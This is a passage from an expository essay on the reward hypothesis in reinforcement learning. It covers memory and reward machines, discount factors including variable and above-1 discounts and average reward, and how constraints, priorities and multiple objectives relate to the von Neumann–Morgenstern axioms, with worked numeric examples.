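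Bowling and colleagues discuss another condition, sequential consistency, that is much harder to reject. It requires that a person's preferences after a given history not depend on what might have happened instead. Independence implies this condition, but some goals with constraints on averages violate it. A person who keeps promises can easily satisfy it, because a promise is part of the history that happened.

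Consistency sometimes requires an agent to take account of the past. In *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations*, Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) add two conditions to the vNM axioms. The first is that an agent should be indifferent between two options if they are equally good by each of its objectives. The second is dynamic consistency, which means that a plan preferred before an action is still preferred after it. They derive an impossibility result and conclude that rational agents with several objectives must be allowed non-Markov rewards. They also connect the result to procrastination.

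Suppose a person wants to finish a report and also to relax. They discount progress on the report by a factor of 0.9 per evening and relaxation by a factor of 0.5, and add the two. An evening of writing is worth 1 and an evening of television is worth 1.5, so on Monday they prefer television that evening. But Tuesday's writing is worth 0.9 to them on Monday and Tuesday's television only 0.75, and the ratio in favor of writing grows with each later evening. The best plan is to watch television on Monday and write every evening after that.

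If the person forgets on Tuesday that an evening has passed and starts discounting afresh, television again wins by 1.5 to 1. They put off writing every evening and never write the report. To carry out the plan, they have to remember how many evenings have passed and keep reducing the weight of relaxation relative to the report. The utility of each history is well defined, so the vNM axioms hold. Memorylessness fails because adding an earlier evening can reverse the preference between writing and television.

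### Enlarging the state

Adding the relevant part of the past to the state also works for the leaves, the guard and the report. The state must include where Bob has mown the lawn in the first case, which side the guard patrolled by day in the second, and the date in the third. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh recommend this kind of repair, as do Bowling and colleagues.

If the state can contain anything, it can contain the whole history. Every set of preferences that satisfies the vNM axioms then has a Markov reward, which is the change in utility at each step. The claim that some state makes the reward Markov is therefore true, but it adds nothing to the vNM theorem, and the reward is still useless to a learner. The reward hypothesis adds to the theorem only if the state's memory is limited.

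One way to limit it is to use a reward machine, which has a finite number of memory states, moves between them when certain events occur, and outputs rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives an example in which an agent has to find equipment, use it to mine gold or platinum, and take the metal to a market. Delivering gold gives a reward of 1, and delivering platinum gives 1.1. The reward depends on what the agent did earlier, but five memory states are enough to record this. When the memory state is included in the agent's state, the reward is Markov and ordinary learning algorithms work.

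A reward machine has finite memory, so it cannot represent every goal. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), it can represent a reward only if a finite set of regular expressions, which are patterns such as "equipment, later gold, later the market", can describe the relevant differences between histories. Because it cannot count without limit, it can reward the first, second and third visits to a place differently, but not every visit according to its number. In tasks of bounded length, the count is bounded too, so a machine can in principle track it, although the machine may become very large.

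Adding memory also increases the amount of experience an agent needs to learn. Each yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, so ten such facts can turn 20 states into about 20,000. A designer therefore wants the smallest memory that works. Haskell shows how to find one for tasks of fixed length. Two histories can be merged if they end in the same physical state, the person is indifferent between them whenever the same plan follows, and this remains true after any further step. Merging all such histories gives the smallest memory that still allows the person's utility to be computed step by step.

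This construction starts from preferences that someone has already specified in full. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents Remap, an algorithm that elicits the memory as well. Remap builds a reward machine by asking which sequences are better and whether a proposed machine is correct. The second question is hard for a person to answer because it covers all possible sequences.

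The agent also needs enough memory to act well. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) gives an exact criterion for a broad class of preferences and tasks of fixed length. An optimal policy exists if and only if, for every group of equal-length histories that the agent cannot tell apart, there is one action that is best after all of them. A guard that remembers only the current shift does not meet this criterion, because the best side to patrol at night depends on where it spent the day. It could still follow the acceptable policy of patrolling north by day and south at night. But if it ever found itself on the south side by day, it would not know to go north that night, and the criterion requires good choices after every history that could occur.

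Whether enlarging the state counts as a defence of the hypothesis also depends on who chooses the state. In their 2021 study of Alice and Bob, Abel and colleagues treat the environment and its states as given, and consider it natural to ask which goals a Markov reward can express there. They grant that history-based rewards are important, but note that these raise the question of whether the states must change too. The guard is hardly a counterexample for an engineer who writes the simulator and can add a memory state in a few minutes, but it remains one for someone who has to use an existing agent with fixed inputs. A record of the past cannot help with the other axioms, because it cannot supply a comparison that Alice is unable to make or a break-even point for a traveller who accepts no risk.

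### Whether to take the hypothesis for granted

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues concede that the reward hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma. It began as a way to organize thinking about goals, and it led to many of the field's best-known algorithms and applications. But they object that researchers often presuppose it. By the theorem, anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, whether or not they have considered them. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they may be giving up and to be open to other ways of describing goals. They name preferences as one alternative and expect that there are others.

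An "if and only if" theorem gives the exact conditions under which a reward will work, but it cannot show that a particular goal meets them. The objection about the past may matter most in practice, because a designer can easily cause violations by leaving something out of the state. These violations are also the easiest to repair. Incomparable values are harder to deal with because the designer has to add something new to the goal.

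An agent can still act optimally for some preferences that no reward expresses. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider tasks of fixed length and preferences that are complete and transitive. They add one half of the independence axiom, which is that if A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same C in the same proportions never makes A's mixture worse than B's. They prove that an optimal policy then exists, and that the agent can find one by working backwards from the last step and choosing a best action after each history. This procedure works like the Bellman equation, but compares lotteries directly instead of comparing numbers. The result covers the traveller who accepts no risk of death for the sake of speed, even though this preference violates continuity and no scalar reward represents it. Without the added condition, there may be no optimal policy, because the plan that is best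 at the start can require a choice that is no longer best when the agent has to make it.

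## Setting the discount factor

In the gardening example, Alice arrived at a discount of 0.9 for mowing by answering a question about gambles. Most designers never ask such a question. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard algorithms typically fix γ at 0.99 or 0.995 in every state. Such a default can be a strange description of what someone wants. If a robot acts ten times a second, γ = 0.99 makes a reward one minute away worth about 0.2 percent of the same reward now. If engineers double the number of actions per second and leave γ alone, the robot looks half as far ahead, even though what they want from it hasn't changed.

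Wang and colleagues separate two roles that γ can play. If the goal is a discounted sum, γ is part of the problem definition. If the goal is a total or a long-run result, a γ below 1 is a choice about estimation that makes estimates of long-run value less noisy but biases them towards the near term. To tell which role γ has in a given task, a designer needs to know what preferences a discount expresses.

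### Koopmans' axioms

The economist Tjalling Koopmans studied endless streams of consumption with no uncertainty. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, did not assume that people prefer good things sooner but derived it, for broad classes of streams, from simple conditions on preferences. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, give a cleaner version with two main axioms:

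- *Initial-tradeoff independence.* How someone trades today's consumption against tomorrow's does not depend on what comes later.
- *Stationarity.* If two streams start with the same consumption, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which stream is better.

Together with some technical conditions, these hold exactly when the person ranks streams by

u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + …,

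where xₜ is the consumption in period t and γ is a single number between 0 and 1.

Stationarity is memorylessness for streams without uncertainty, and memorylessness alone allows a different multiplier for each step. The other axiom makes the discount constant by requiring that the choice between two consumption plans for today and tomorrow not depend on how good the later future is. If today's consumption affected the discount, the choice would depend on the later future, because changing the discount rescales the value of everything that follows.

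Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical condition empirically. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 next week, but prefer $110 in 53 weeks to $100 in 52 weeks. This violates stationarity because removing the 52-week delay common to both options reverses the preference. Economists model such people with hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

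Koopmans also required people to rank every conceivable consumption stream, without foreseeing that his axioms would then hold only if utility is bounded. If utility has no upper limit, consumption in some streams grows fast enough to make the discounted sum of utility infinite. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this restriction by excluding streams whose remote future matters too much.

Alexander and Sobel's *Preferences, Risk Neutrality and Risk-Sensitive Mdps* gives four axioms under which preferences over uncertain streams again correspond to discounting. Suppose a stream pays 10 in this period and either 0 or 20 in the next, with equal probability. With a discount factor of 0.9, its present value is either 10 or 28, with equal probability, and the person compares streams by such uncertain present values. Risk neutrality requires a further condition beyond the four axioms.

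### The cliff

Pitis doubts that a constant discount suits every rational goal, and illustrates this with someone who must walk forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can step down from the high path to the middle one, and from there to the low one, but cannot climb back up. The second column of the table gives the utilities that Pitis assigns to seven plans.

| Plan | Assigned utility | Three-state MDP, γ = 0.9 |
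|---|---|---|
| Low path forever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle path, one step along, then down | 70 | 70 |
| Middle path forever | 0 | −20 |
| From the high path, down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, one step along, then down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path forever | 50 | −30 |

An MDP with one state for each path has five rewards, three for walking along a path and two for stepping down. The utilities of the five plans that don't involve walking forever on either upper path determine all five rewards. A step along the middle path followed by a descent worth 80 must total 70, so that step earns 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2. Similarly, a step along the high path earns 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Walking forever is then worth −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path. The MDP therefore ranks walking the middle path forever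 above walking the high path forever, but the assigned utility of the high path is 50 greater.

No other fixed γ below 1 corrects the order. The first step of delay before descending lowers the utility by 10 on both upper paths, from 80 to 70 on the middle path and from 70 to 60 on the high one. With a fixed γ, the second step lowers it by 10γ, the third by 10γ², and so on, so delaying forever lowers it by 10/(1 − γ) on either path. The middle path therefore always ends up 10 above the high one. To match the assigned utilities, endless delay would have to lower the utility by 80 on the middle path but only 20 on the high one.

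These two costs also show which discounts would work. Setting 10/(1 − γ) equal to 80 gives γ = 0.875, and setting it equal to 20 gives γ = 0.5. Pitis uses these values in a set of rewards and discounts that fits all seven plans:

| Step | Reward | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Along the low path | 10 | 0.9 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 |
| Along the middle path | 0 | 0.875 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 |
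| Along the high path | 25 | 0.5 |

Walking the high path forever is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. Each step there is pleasant but halves the weight of everything after it. Since Pitis stipulates the utilities, the example shows that such preferences are coherent, but not that they are common.

### Seven axioms for a variable discount

These preferences in the cliff example can be called coherent because they satisfy seven axioms. The axioms apply to preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a starting state and a policy to follow from it. Pitis avoids ranking trajectories alone because a trajectory leaves out dangers that the agent risked but escaped. Ranking policies alone is also a problem, because one policy may be better than another in one part of the environment and worse in another part. Preferences between prospects must not depend on the time or on earlier history, which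 a designer can ensure by enlarging the state.

The first four axioms are a version of the vNM axioms. The other three concern plans:

- *Irrelevance of unrealizable actions.* If two policies lead to exactly the same behaviour from some state, they are equally good there. This excludes Alice's demand about a yard that the robot never visits.
- *Dynamic consistency.* As before, acting must not reverse a preference between plans. The second comparison comes after the agent has acted but before it learns which state results.
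- *Horizon continuity.* Following a plan for n steps and then switching to another plan becomes as good as following the first plan forever as n grows. The distant future therefore cannot dominate.

The proof that these axioms yield a reward and a discount follows the earlier one for memorylessness. Fix a state s and an action a. Dynamic consistency ensures that the utility of taking a and then following a plan Π ranks plans in the same way as the expected utility of Π from the next state s′. A lottery between two plans is itself a plan, so both are vNM utilities, and they can again differ only in origin and scale:

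U(s, a then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)].

The reward is R(s, a), and the discount is the positive number Γ(s, a). The axioms don't require Γ to be the same for every state and action. Every ordinary MDP with γ below 1 satisfies the axioms, but the cliff example shows that preferences can satisfy them without fitting such an MDP. Bowling and colleagues' temporal γ-indifference also lets the discount vary from step to step.

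One weakness is that the axioms require comparisons the agent never makes. It only chooses between prospects that start in its current state, so it never has to decide whether it would rather be on the high path or the middle one. Pitis imagines a designer choosing which situation to put the agent in, but concedes that people would find it hard to express such preferences.

### The optimizing MDP

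A fixed discount can still lead to the right behaviour. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis constructs an "optimizing MDP" with the rewards

R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γE[U\*(s′)],

where U\*(s, a) is the utility of taking action a and then acting as well as possible, and U\*(s′) is the utility of the best policy from the next state. Rearranging this gives the Bellman equation with U\* as its solution, so the best policy and its value are both correct.

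Under the rewards in the three-state MDP for the cliff, for example, the best plan is to step down to the low path at once. This is worth 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one, the same as the assigned utilities. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour therefore cannot tell whether the discount varies. But a designer must already know the utility of acting optimally to calculate these rewards. With γ = 0, each reward is the full long-run utility of the action, so the agent does not need to plan.

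The optimizing MDP can misrank suboptimal policies, which matters if the learner never finds the optimal one. Suppose a learner on the high path hasn't discovered the way down from the middle path to the low one, so it is choosing between staying on the high path and moving to the middle path for good. In the optimizing MDP, staying is worth −30 and moving is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the learner moves. Under the variable discounts, staying is worth 50 and moving is worth −2, so the learner loses 52 units of utility even though it correctly maximizes the return it was given among the options it knows.

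Pitis also shows that, when there are finitely many states, a policy's true shortfall from the best policy is a linear function of its shortfalls in the optimizing MDP, so a policy that is optimal in the MDP is truly optimal. But the sizes of the shortfalls can differ. In the MDP, staying forever on either upper path falls 100 short of the best plan from the same place, but the true shortfall is 80 on the middle path and 20 on the high one. Getting closer to the optimum in the MDP therefore doesn't guarantee a true improvement. Pitis thinks this may be a serious problem, because general-purpose preferences may be so complex that no intelligent agent ever acts on them optimally.

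### Discounts as a design tool

Researchers already used variable discounts for practical reasons. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) separates the environment from the task, so that several tasks can share one environment. Each task has its own rewards and its own discounts. The discount for each transition is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the state, the action and the next state. A discount of 0 marks the end of an episode. For example, a program that plays one chess game after another can treat them as a single endless task, with a discount of 0 on the transition from one game to the next.

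White tests several discounts on a simulated taxi that must collect a passenger and deliver them. Each step gives a reward of −1, and turning adds a penalty that doubles with the passenger on board. If the discount is 0 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi ignores everything after the pickup on its way there. It turns as little as possible before the pickup but has to turn more afterward, and its total reward is −8. A discount of 0.1 at the pickup gives later rewards a little weight, and the taxi finds the best route, with a total of −7.7.

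In another version, the discount is 0 whenever the taxi is at the pickup point with the passenger inside. The taxi then keeps driving back to that point, because each visit cuts off all later costs, and it never delivers the passenger. White judges these routes by their undiscounted totals, so the discount of 0.1 serves to divide up the task and does not mean that the ride matters a tenth as much as the approach.

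### Discounts above 1

White's discounts never exceed 1, and neither do those of Bowling and colleagues, who build the cap into their definition of a cumulative sum. Pitis allows larger ones, provided that the long run is still discounted. Suppose that a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which the best plan is worth 80. If the discount on the high path is 1.2, the value U of trying to stay there satisfies

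U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. The discounted sum would be infinite for a walker who never tripped, but the probability of that is zero. The chance of staying up reduces the effective discount to 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein derived almost the same formula earlier but concluded that the discount cannot exceed 1. They assume that every conceivable history has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose some step had a discount above 1. If the step earned any reward, repeating it forever would produce an infinite total. If it earned none, putting more and more copies of it before a history with non-zero utility would make the utility grow without limit.

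Pitis replies that many of these histories are impossible. A chess player doesn't need to rate making the same opening pawn move forever. This reply is convincing if the environment is known, but then whether a discount of 1.2 is acceptable depends on that environment, because the walker's chance of tripping must exceed one in six. A designer who wants to state a goal before knowing the environment, as Bowling and colleagues do, cannot check this condition, so a cap of 1 is the safer convention.

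Some economic models use discounts above 1. Stachurski and Zhang (2019), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting*, mention a study of government spending with a discount of 1.02. They prove that an optimal policy exists and that value iteration finds it as long as the expected product of the discounts over some number of periods is below 1 from every starting point. If the discount alternated between 1.02 and 0.9, for example, the product over two periods would be 0.918. A single update could then enlarge the errors, but they would still shrink over several updates. The result assumes that outside conditions determine the discount, so it does not cover the cliff, where the discount depends on the walker's choices. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) allows the discount to depend on the state, the action and the next state, and also proves optimality under weaker conditions than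 a fixed bound below 1.

### Average reward

A policy's average reward is its long-run reward per step. In the Left–Right example, it is 1 for an agent that crosses and 0 for one that never does, and no discount is needed. Temporary differences in reward don't affect the average, so crossing now and crossing after a million steps count as equally good. The rule of Bowling and colleagues distinguishes the two because it compares running totals.

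In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff, Sutton and colleagues (2019) recommend average reward for continuing tasks, which have no natural end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre. Every finite MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but in a large one the program cannot store a separate action for each state. It relies instead on function approximation, in which one formula with adjustable settings covers many states. The formula usually cannot express the optimal policy, and among the policies it can express, there may be none that is best from every state.

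The robot guard can illustrate this. Suppose it cannot tell day from night, so it has to patrol the same side in both shifts. A north patrol earns 1 by day and 0 by night, and a south patrol earns 0 by day and 1.05 by night. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

| Policy | Value from a day shift | Value from a night shift | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always north | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Always south | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

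The north policy is better starting from a day shift and the south policy is better starting from a night shift, so neither is optimal. Choosing between them requires deciding how much each starting point counts. If the guard's first shift is a day shift and only that starting point counts, the north policy is better. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to the beginning of a task that never ends. After about three weeks, the south policy's total reward is higher and stays higher.

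Some researchers prefer to weight each state's value by the share of time the policy spends in that state. For the north policy, the weighted average is (5.26 + 4.74)/2 = 5, and multiplying it by 1 − γ = 0.1 gives 0.5, the policy's average reward. This equality holds for every γ below 1, so with these weights the discount factor does not affect which policy is best.

Ordinary discounted algorithms do not necessarily maximize average reward. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses between a reward of +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. If both choices return the agent to the start after five steps, always choosing +2 yields twice the average reward. But a Q-learning agent compares discounted values, so it chooses +2 only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above about 0.84.

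Raising γ far enough solves this problem in any finite MDP, at least for programs that can represent every policy. A policy that remains optimal for all discounts sufficiently close to 1 is called Blackwell optimal, after the statistician David Blackwell, and it also maximizes average reward. In the Left–Right example, any γ above 0.5 is close enough. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) shows that, even when γ is high enough for a Blackwell-optimal policy to be optimal under the classical definition, other policies may be optimal without being Blackwell optimal. In one of its examples, a Blackwell-optimal action is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but at γ = 0.75 it ties with an action that is not Blackwell optimal. The paper therefore defines a higher threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell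 optimal. Naik and colleagues object that designers do not know such thresholds in advance, because the thresholds depend on how long actions take to have consequences, and that most algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1.

The title of their paper overstates what the argument establishes. A discounted objective is well defined once someone specifies where the agent starts, and a person who cares more about the early part of the agent's life has good reason to use one. The argument is strongest when nobody has that preference and γ is there only to keep the sums finite.

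In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) study a task in which discounting does reflect something the designer wants. A language model receives a question, writes out its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Discounting that reward once for each token of reasoning favours short answers. The questions provide a fixed distribution of starting states, so any two policies can be compared, even if the model can represent only some policies.

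For a finite set of policies, Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the most accurate one, with ties broken in favor of the shortest average correct answer. A lower γ can favor a less accurate policy. Suppose one policy always answers correctly at the third step, and another answers at the second step but is right only 90 percent of the time. Their values are γ² and 0.9γ, so the first policy is better only if γ is above 0.9. In experiments on mathematics problems, discounting substantially shortened the reasoning, and accuracy matched that of training without discounting.

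*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) observes that most leading algorithms optimize a discounted sum, although researchers usually report total or average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) follows this practice openly, using discounted algorithms because researchers understand them better and scoring them by average reward. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) repeats the objection about function approximation as a reason to optimize average reward directly.

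### Learning the discount

If γ is only an aid to estimation, a program can try to learn a suitable γ for each state. A learning program adjusts its estimate for a state towards a target, the reward plus γ times its estimate for the next state. The obvious method is to adjust γ as well, to shrink the gap between estimate and target. Wang and colleagues found that this fails because the program can shrink the gap by lowering γ, which makes the target depend less on the future. In their test, γ could range from 0.9 to 0.999, and the method settled at about 0.911 in nearly every state.

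Their method, AdaGamma, instead sets γ so that the one-step target matches a return measured over several steps with a separate reference discount. The learned discounts then averaged about 0.971 and varied roughly fifteen times as much between states. They added AdaGamma to two widely used algorithms, SAC and PPO, and compared it with a fixed γ of 0.99 over five runs per task. With SAC, the average score rose from 5,371 to 6,908 on a simulated humanoid and from 3,101 to 4,130 on a four-legged robot, though the second result varied widely between runs. The gains with PPO were smaller. Fixing γ at the average of the learned values did not match AdaGamma on any of the three main tasks, so the benefit did not come just from finding a better constant.

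Wang and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese retailer JD.com, also ran a four-week trial in which the program chose which discount coupons to recommend to about a million users of the company's logistics platform. Users in the AdaGamma group placed more orders in response to the recommendations than users in the ordinary SAC group, while the two groups received almost the same overall subsidy. The company measured success by orders and used the varying γ to increase them.

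## Handling several objectives, constraints and requirements about what stays possible

A designer with several objectives must decide how much weight to give each one, as well as how much to give later rewards. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi between an airport and a university that should be safe, punctual and energy-efficient. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, suspects that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives, such as limiting the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. If the reward hypothesis covers such goals, a single reward must be able to express several objectives.

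### When one reward can replace several

Suppose Alice's garden robot also looks after her neighbour's garden, and she writes one reward for each garden. Every policy then has two expected returns. Tending only Alice's garden gives (4, 0), and tending only the neighbour's gives (0, 4). To choose a policy, Alice needs a rule that ranks such pairs. Skalse and Abate call a goal of this kind scalarizable when one Markov reward ranks all policies exactly as the rule does, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. They prove that if any reward does this, a weighted sum

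R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

does it too, for some fixed weights.

To see why, suppose the robot tosses a fair coin once, then tends only Alice's garden on heads and only the neighbour's on tails. Its expected returns are (2, 2). Under any single reward, the value of this policy is also halfway between the values of the two policies it mixes. A reward that makes two policies equally good therefore makes every mixture of them equally good. On a graph with one axis per garden, policies of equal value lie on parallel straight lines, which is the pattern a weighted sum produces.

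In the general proof, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, as in the linear programs for finding a reward. If Alice's rule depends only on the expected returns for the two gardens, policies that agree on both must have the same value under the single reward. That value is then a linear function that cannot change while the two returns stay fixed, so it must be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

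In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups of people. Each member has a vNM utility, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Skalse and Abate's version, each reward corresponds to a member and each history to an outcome. Their theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's, which assumes finitely many outcomes and preferences over all lotteries on them. An environment can have infinitely many histories, and its policies produce only some of the possible lotteries.

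The theorem rules out four natural ways of combining objectives:

- *Best worst case.* Alice ranks policies by whichever garden does worse. Tending only one garden scores 0, whichever garden it is, but the coin-tossing policy scores 2. No single reward can put a mixture above two policies that tie.
- *Thresholds.* Alice counts how many objectives reach a minimum. If the minimum for her garden is 5, returns of 6 and 8 are equally good, so her garden must have a weight of 0. But then a return of 4 is equally good too.
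- *Strict priority.* Alice compares policies on safety and uses speed only to break ties. If speed has any positive weight, a large enough gain in speed outweighs a small enough loss of safety. If its weight is 0, it cannot break ties.
- *Constraints.* Alice wants the fastest policy that reaches a minimum level of safety, and ranks policies below that level by safety alone. Speed needs a weight of 0 below the minimum and safety needs a weight of 0 above it.

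There are exceptions when the objectives do not conflict. For example, if every policy already meets the constraint, the reward for speed alone is enough.

For rules about expected returns, an agent can randomize instead of remembering what it has collected. Szepesvári shows that for any policy, some policy without memory takes each action in each state the same expected discounted number of times. The intuition Skalse and Abate suggest for the theorem, that the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected, is therefore not quite right for these rules. However, the policy without memory may have to randomize, and a Markov reward can never make that necessary, because some deterministic policy is always optimal.

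### A limit on an average

Constraints are probably the most common of the four in engineering. A constrained MDP has one reward to maximize and others whose expected returns must reach set minimums. Bowling and colleagues use a small example to show which axioms such a goal violates. An agent acts twice, choosing L or R each time, and each history has a total for two rewards:

| History | Total r₁ | Total r₂ |
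|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximize the expected total of r₁ while keeping the expected total of r₂ at 0 or more. A lottery that meets this limit is better than any that does not.

To test independence, take A = ½RL + ½RR and B = LL, and then mix each of them equally with RR:

| Lottery | Expected r₁ | Expected r₂ | Meets the limit |
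|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| ½A + ½RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| ½B + ½RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. Mixing each with the same alternative produces two lotteries that both meet the limit, and the one containing B is now better because it has the higher r₁. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

For continuity, let D = ½LR + ½RR, which has an expected r₁ of 0 and an expected r₂ of 0. The ranking is A, then D, then LL. Continuity requires some p for which pA + (1 − p)LL is exactly as good as D. But the expected r₂ of this mixture is −(1 − p), so it breaks the limit for every p below 1 and is worse than D. At p = 1 it is simply A, which is better than D. (Bowling and colleagues use RR as the worst outcome here and call it infeasible, but RR meets the limit, so the example needs LL or LR instead.)

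The failure of independence also makes the agent change its mind. Suppose a coin toss gives RR on tails and lets the agent choose between A and LL on heads. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose LL, because the chance of RR offsets LL's negative r₂. Once the coin lands heads, RR is no longer possible, so LL breaks the limit and the agent prefers A. This violates sequential consistency, because the agent's preference between A and LL depends on whether the coin might still land tails.

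The reversal is less strange when the average is over events that all happen. A company with a limit on the average emissions of its thousand taxis can let some taxis exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. When a single taxi makes a single trip, the lower-emission outcomes that would offset a high one are only possibilities.

### Why the right weight is not enough

Engineers often handle a constraint by adding it to the reward with a weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Szepesvári uses a variant of the Left–Right example to show how this can fail. Crossing from Left to Right earns +1 under the main reward r₀ and −1 under the constraint reward r₁. Staying in Left earns 0 under both, and staying in Right earns +1 under both. The discount factor is 0, so only the first step counts. The constraint is that the expected r₁ must be at least 0.

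Suppose the agent starts in Left with probability 0.8 and crosses from there with probability q. Its expected r₁ is 0.2 − 0.8q, so the constraint limits q to at most 0.25. At q = 0.25, the expected r₀ is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. An agent that never crosses gets only 0.2, and one that always crosses breaks the constraint, so the best policy has to randomize. The best policy also depends on the probability of starting in Left. If that were 0.6, the best q would be 2/3.

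With the combined reward r₀ + λr₁, crossing earns 1 − λ and staying in Left earns 0. The agent always crosses if λ is below 1 and never crosses if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the correct multiplier, every policy has the same value, so the optimal policies include the constrained solution, but also the policy that breaks the constraint and the one that wastes half the obtainable reward.

Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every strategy wins equally often, but only playing all three equally often is safe if the opponent can adapt. Learning algorithms for constrained problems can use the same idea by adjusting λ while the policy is changing, so that λ soon changes if a policy exploits its current value.

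A designer may object to randomizing, since it is hard to explain to a customer or an accident investigator why an outcome was left to chance. But requiring a deterministic policy makes the problem much harder, because deciding whether any such policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard. Szepesvári's proof uses a map of N places and an agent that earns 1 each time it leaves home. Constraints can force the agent's discounted return to equal exactly 1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + …, so it must come home every N steps. A deterministic agent can do this only by visiting every place once per round, and finding such a tour is a classic NP-hard problem.

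### Strict priority without continuity

Strict priority violates fewer axioms than a constraint does. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom of the vNM theorem, preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence still maximize an expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers. The first number that differs between two lists determines which list ranks higher. This is called a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

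Hausner's theorem does not specify how many numbers the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two are enough if one outcome is catastrophic and two assumptions replace continuity. The first is that continuity still holds among lotteries that exclude the catastrophe. The second, a new axiom called *Safety First*, is that any lottery with a positive probability of catastrophe, however small, is worse than every lottery that excludes it.

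The utility of a safe outcome is then (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary vNM utility, and the utility of the catastrophe is (−1, 0). In a lottery, the first number is minus the probability of catastrophe, and the second is the expected value of u′, with the catastrophe counted as 0. For example, a route with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe that is otherwise worth 10 has utility (−0.01, 9.9). A route with a 0.9 percent chance that is otherwise worth 3 has utility (−0.009, 2.973), which is better because its first number is higher. If both routes had a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the first route would be better.

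Memorylessness extends this to sequences. For an event e that is not itself a catastrophe and does not end the task, followed by a future h,

u(e·h) = ( u₁(h), (1 + u₁(h))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(h) ).

The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the future stays safe, so the reward for e counts only in that case. Suppose the reward for e is 2, γ(e) is 1, and the future has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and is otherwise worth 5. The future has utility (−0.1, 4.5), and the whole sequence has utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 2 + 4.5) = (−0.1, 6.3).

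In the general case, each event has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the discount factor. The matrix lets higher priorities affect the numbers for lower ones, but not the reverse. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that such a lexicographic MDP, if finite, has an optimal policy that is deterministic, needs no memory and is best from every starting state. The agent can find the best action in each state by comparing lists instead of numbers. Of these guarantees, constrained MDPs keep only one, which is that a policy without memory suffices for a given starting state. Planning therefore seems to depend heavily on independence and little on continuity.

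The proof assumes that every number in the list is discounted. The Safety First formula leaves the probability of catastrophe undiscounted, so the theorem does not cover it directly. For tasks of fixed length, Colaço Carr and colleagues' result about working backwards from the last step does cover it.

Strict priorities are also hard to use in practice because almost every action slightly changes the probability of an accident. A taxi that puts safety strictly first will stay parked if driving adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash, so punctuality never affects its choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priorities suit only objectives that people cannot trade off, which may be uncommon. They mention an earlier algorithm that allows some slack in each objective, but slack turns the priority back into something like a constraint. Strict priority is more plausible when ties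 are common, as when a robot's first priority is to reach its goal and its second is to take as little time as possible.

### What could have happened

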